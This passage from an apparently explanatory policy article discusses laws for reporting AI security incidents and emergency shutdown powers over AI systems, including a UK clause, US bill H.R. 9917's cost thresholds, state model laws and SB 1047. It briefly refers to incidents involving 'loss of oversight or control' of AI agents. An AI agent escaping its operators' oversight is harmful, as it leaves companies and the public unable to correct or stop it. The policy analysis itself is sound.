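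The clause that ministers tabled on 19 October is mainly about learning from incidents. Telecompaper says the clause aims to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. On Smith's reading, ministers could inspect a foreign developer if an energy company or data centre used one of its models, because the developer would count as a critical supplier.

Miller objects that the clause depends on a "loss of oversight or control", and many businesses never had any oversight of their agents to lose. Companies could still choose whether to report near misses. That matters because the alarm at OpenAI in June came about two weeks before the attack. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had warned a little earlier, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that reporting duties might apply only to the "victims", the operators of essential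 services, and not to AI companies. If Smith is right about scope, the clause partly addresses that complaint.

### When a draft goes out of date

Thresholds in an AI law can become obsolete quickly. H.R. 9917 covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at "prevailing" cloud prices. Suppose a developer uses $150 million of computing to build a model and cloud prices then fall by half. The same computing would cost $75 million, so the model might no longer be covered, even though it would be just as dangerous. Developers may also learn to build equally capable models with less computing. And the revenue test excludes a company that has spent heavily on a powerful model but hasn't sold much yet.

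The bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of covered systems and companies every year. This flexibility is useful, but it also lets one official decide how much of the industry the emergency power covers. The secretary cannot change the definition of a covered incident, which contains the testing exclusion. Only Congress could fix that definition, whose weakness the Hugging Face breach had exposed before Lieu introduced the bill.

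Nobody has a legal duty to update a bill that sits unpublished in a committee's files. Staff from both parties could review it every six months and check whether it would have covered the AI system in the latest incident and allowed an order in time. The review would take a few days and would also show whether the parties still agreed on the text, which matters because a standby bill saves little time if members reopen the argument during an emergency.

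### Ready-made laws for the states

Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, so a standby bill may be useless in an emergency. The Texas legislature has a regular session of 140 days every two years, and only the governor can call it back in between. A shutdown power that required a new law or an activating vote could be unavailable there for more than a year unless the governor called a special session. A standing power with a short time limit would suit such a state better, perhaps with a small committee of legislators who could end an order while the legislature was out of session.

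States can share the drafting of emergency laws. After the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, lawyers at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities wrote the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act for legislatures to adapt. Critics thought the first version gave governors too much power over people and property, and the lawyers revised it within two months. Dozens of states later adopted parts of it. With a model AI law, arguments about triggers and appeals could likewise take place once, in public, instead of in fifty capitals during a crisis.

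In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down models that cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. His objection resembles Thierer's, but Newsom's suggests covering more systems, while Thierer would prefer no mandate.

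H.R. 9917 contains no general ban on state AI laws, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast. States could therefore act first. But a state's order would be most effective against a developer with offices or servers in that state, so an emergency law in California could affect people worldwide, while the same law in a state with no developers or data centres might protect very few.
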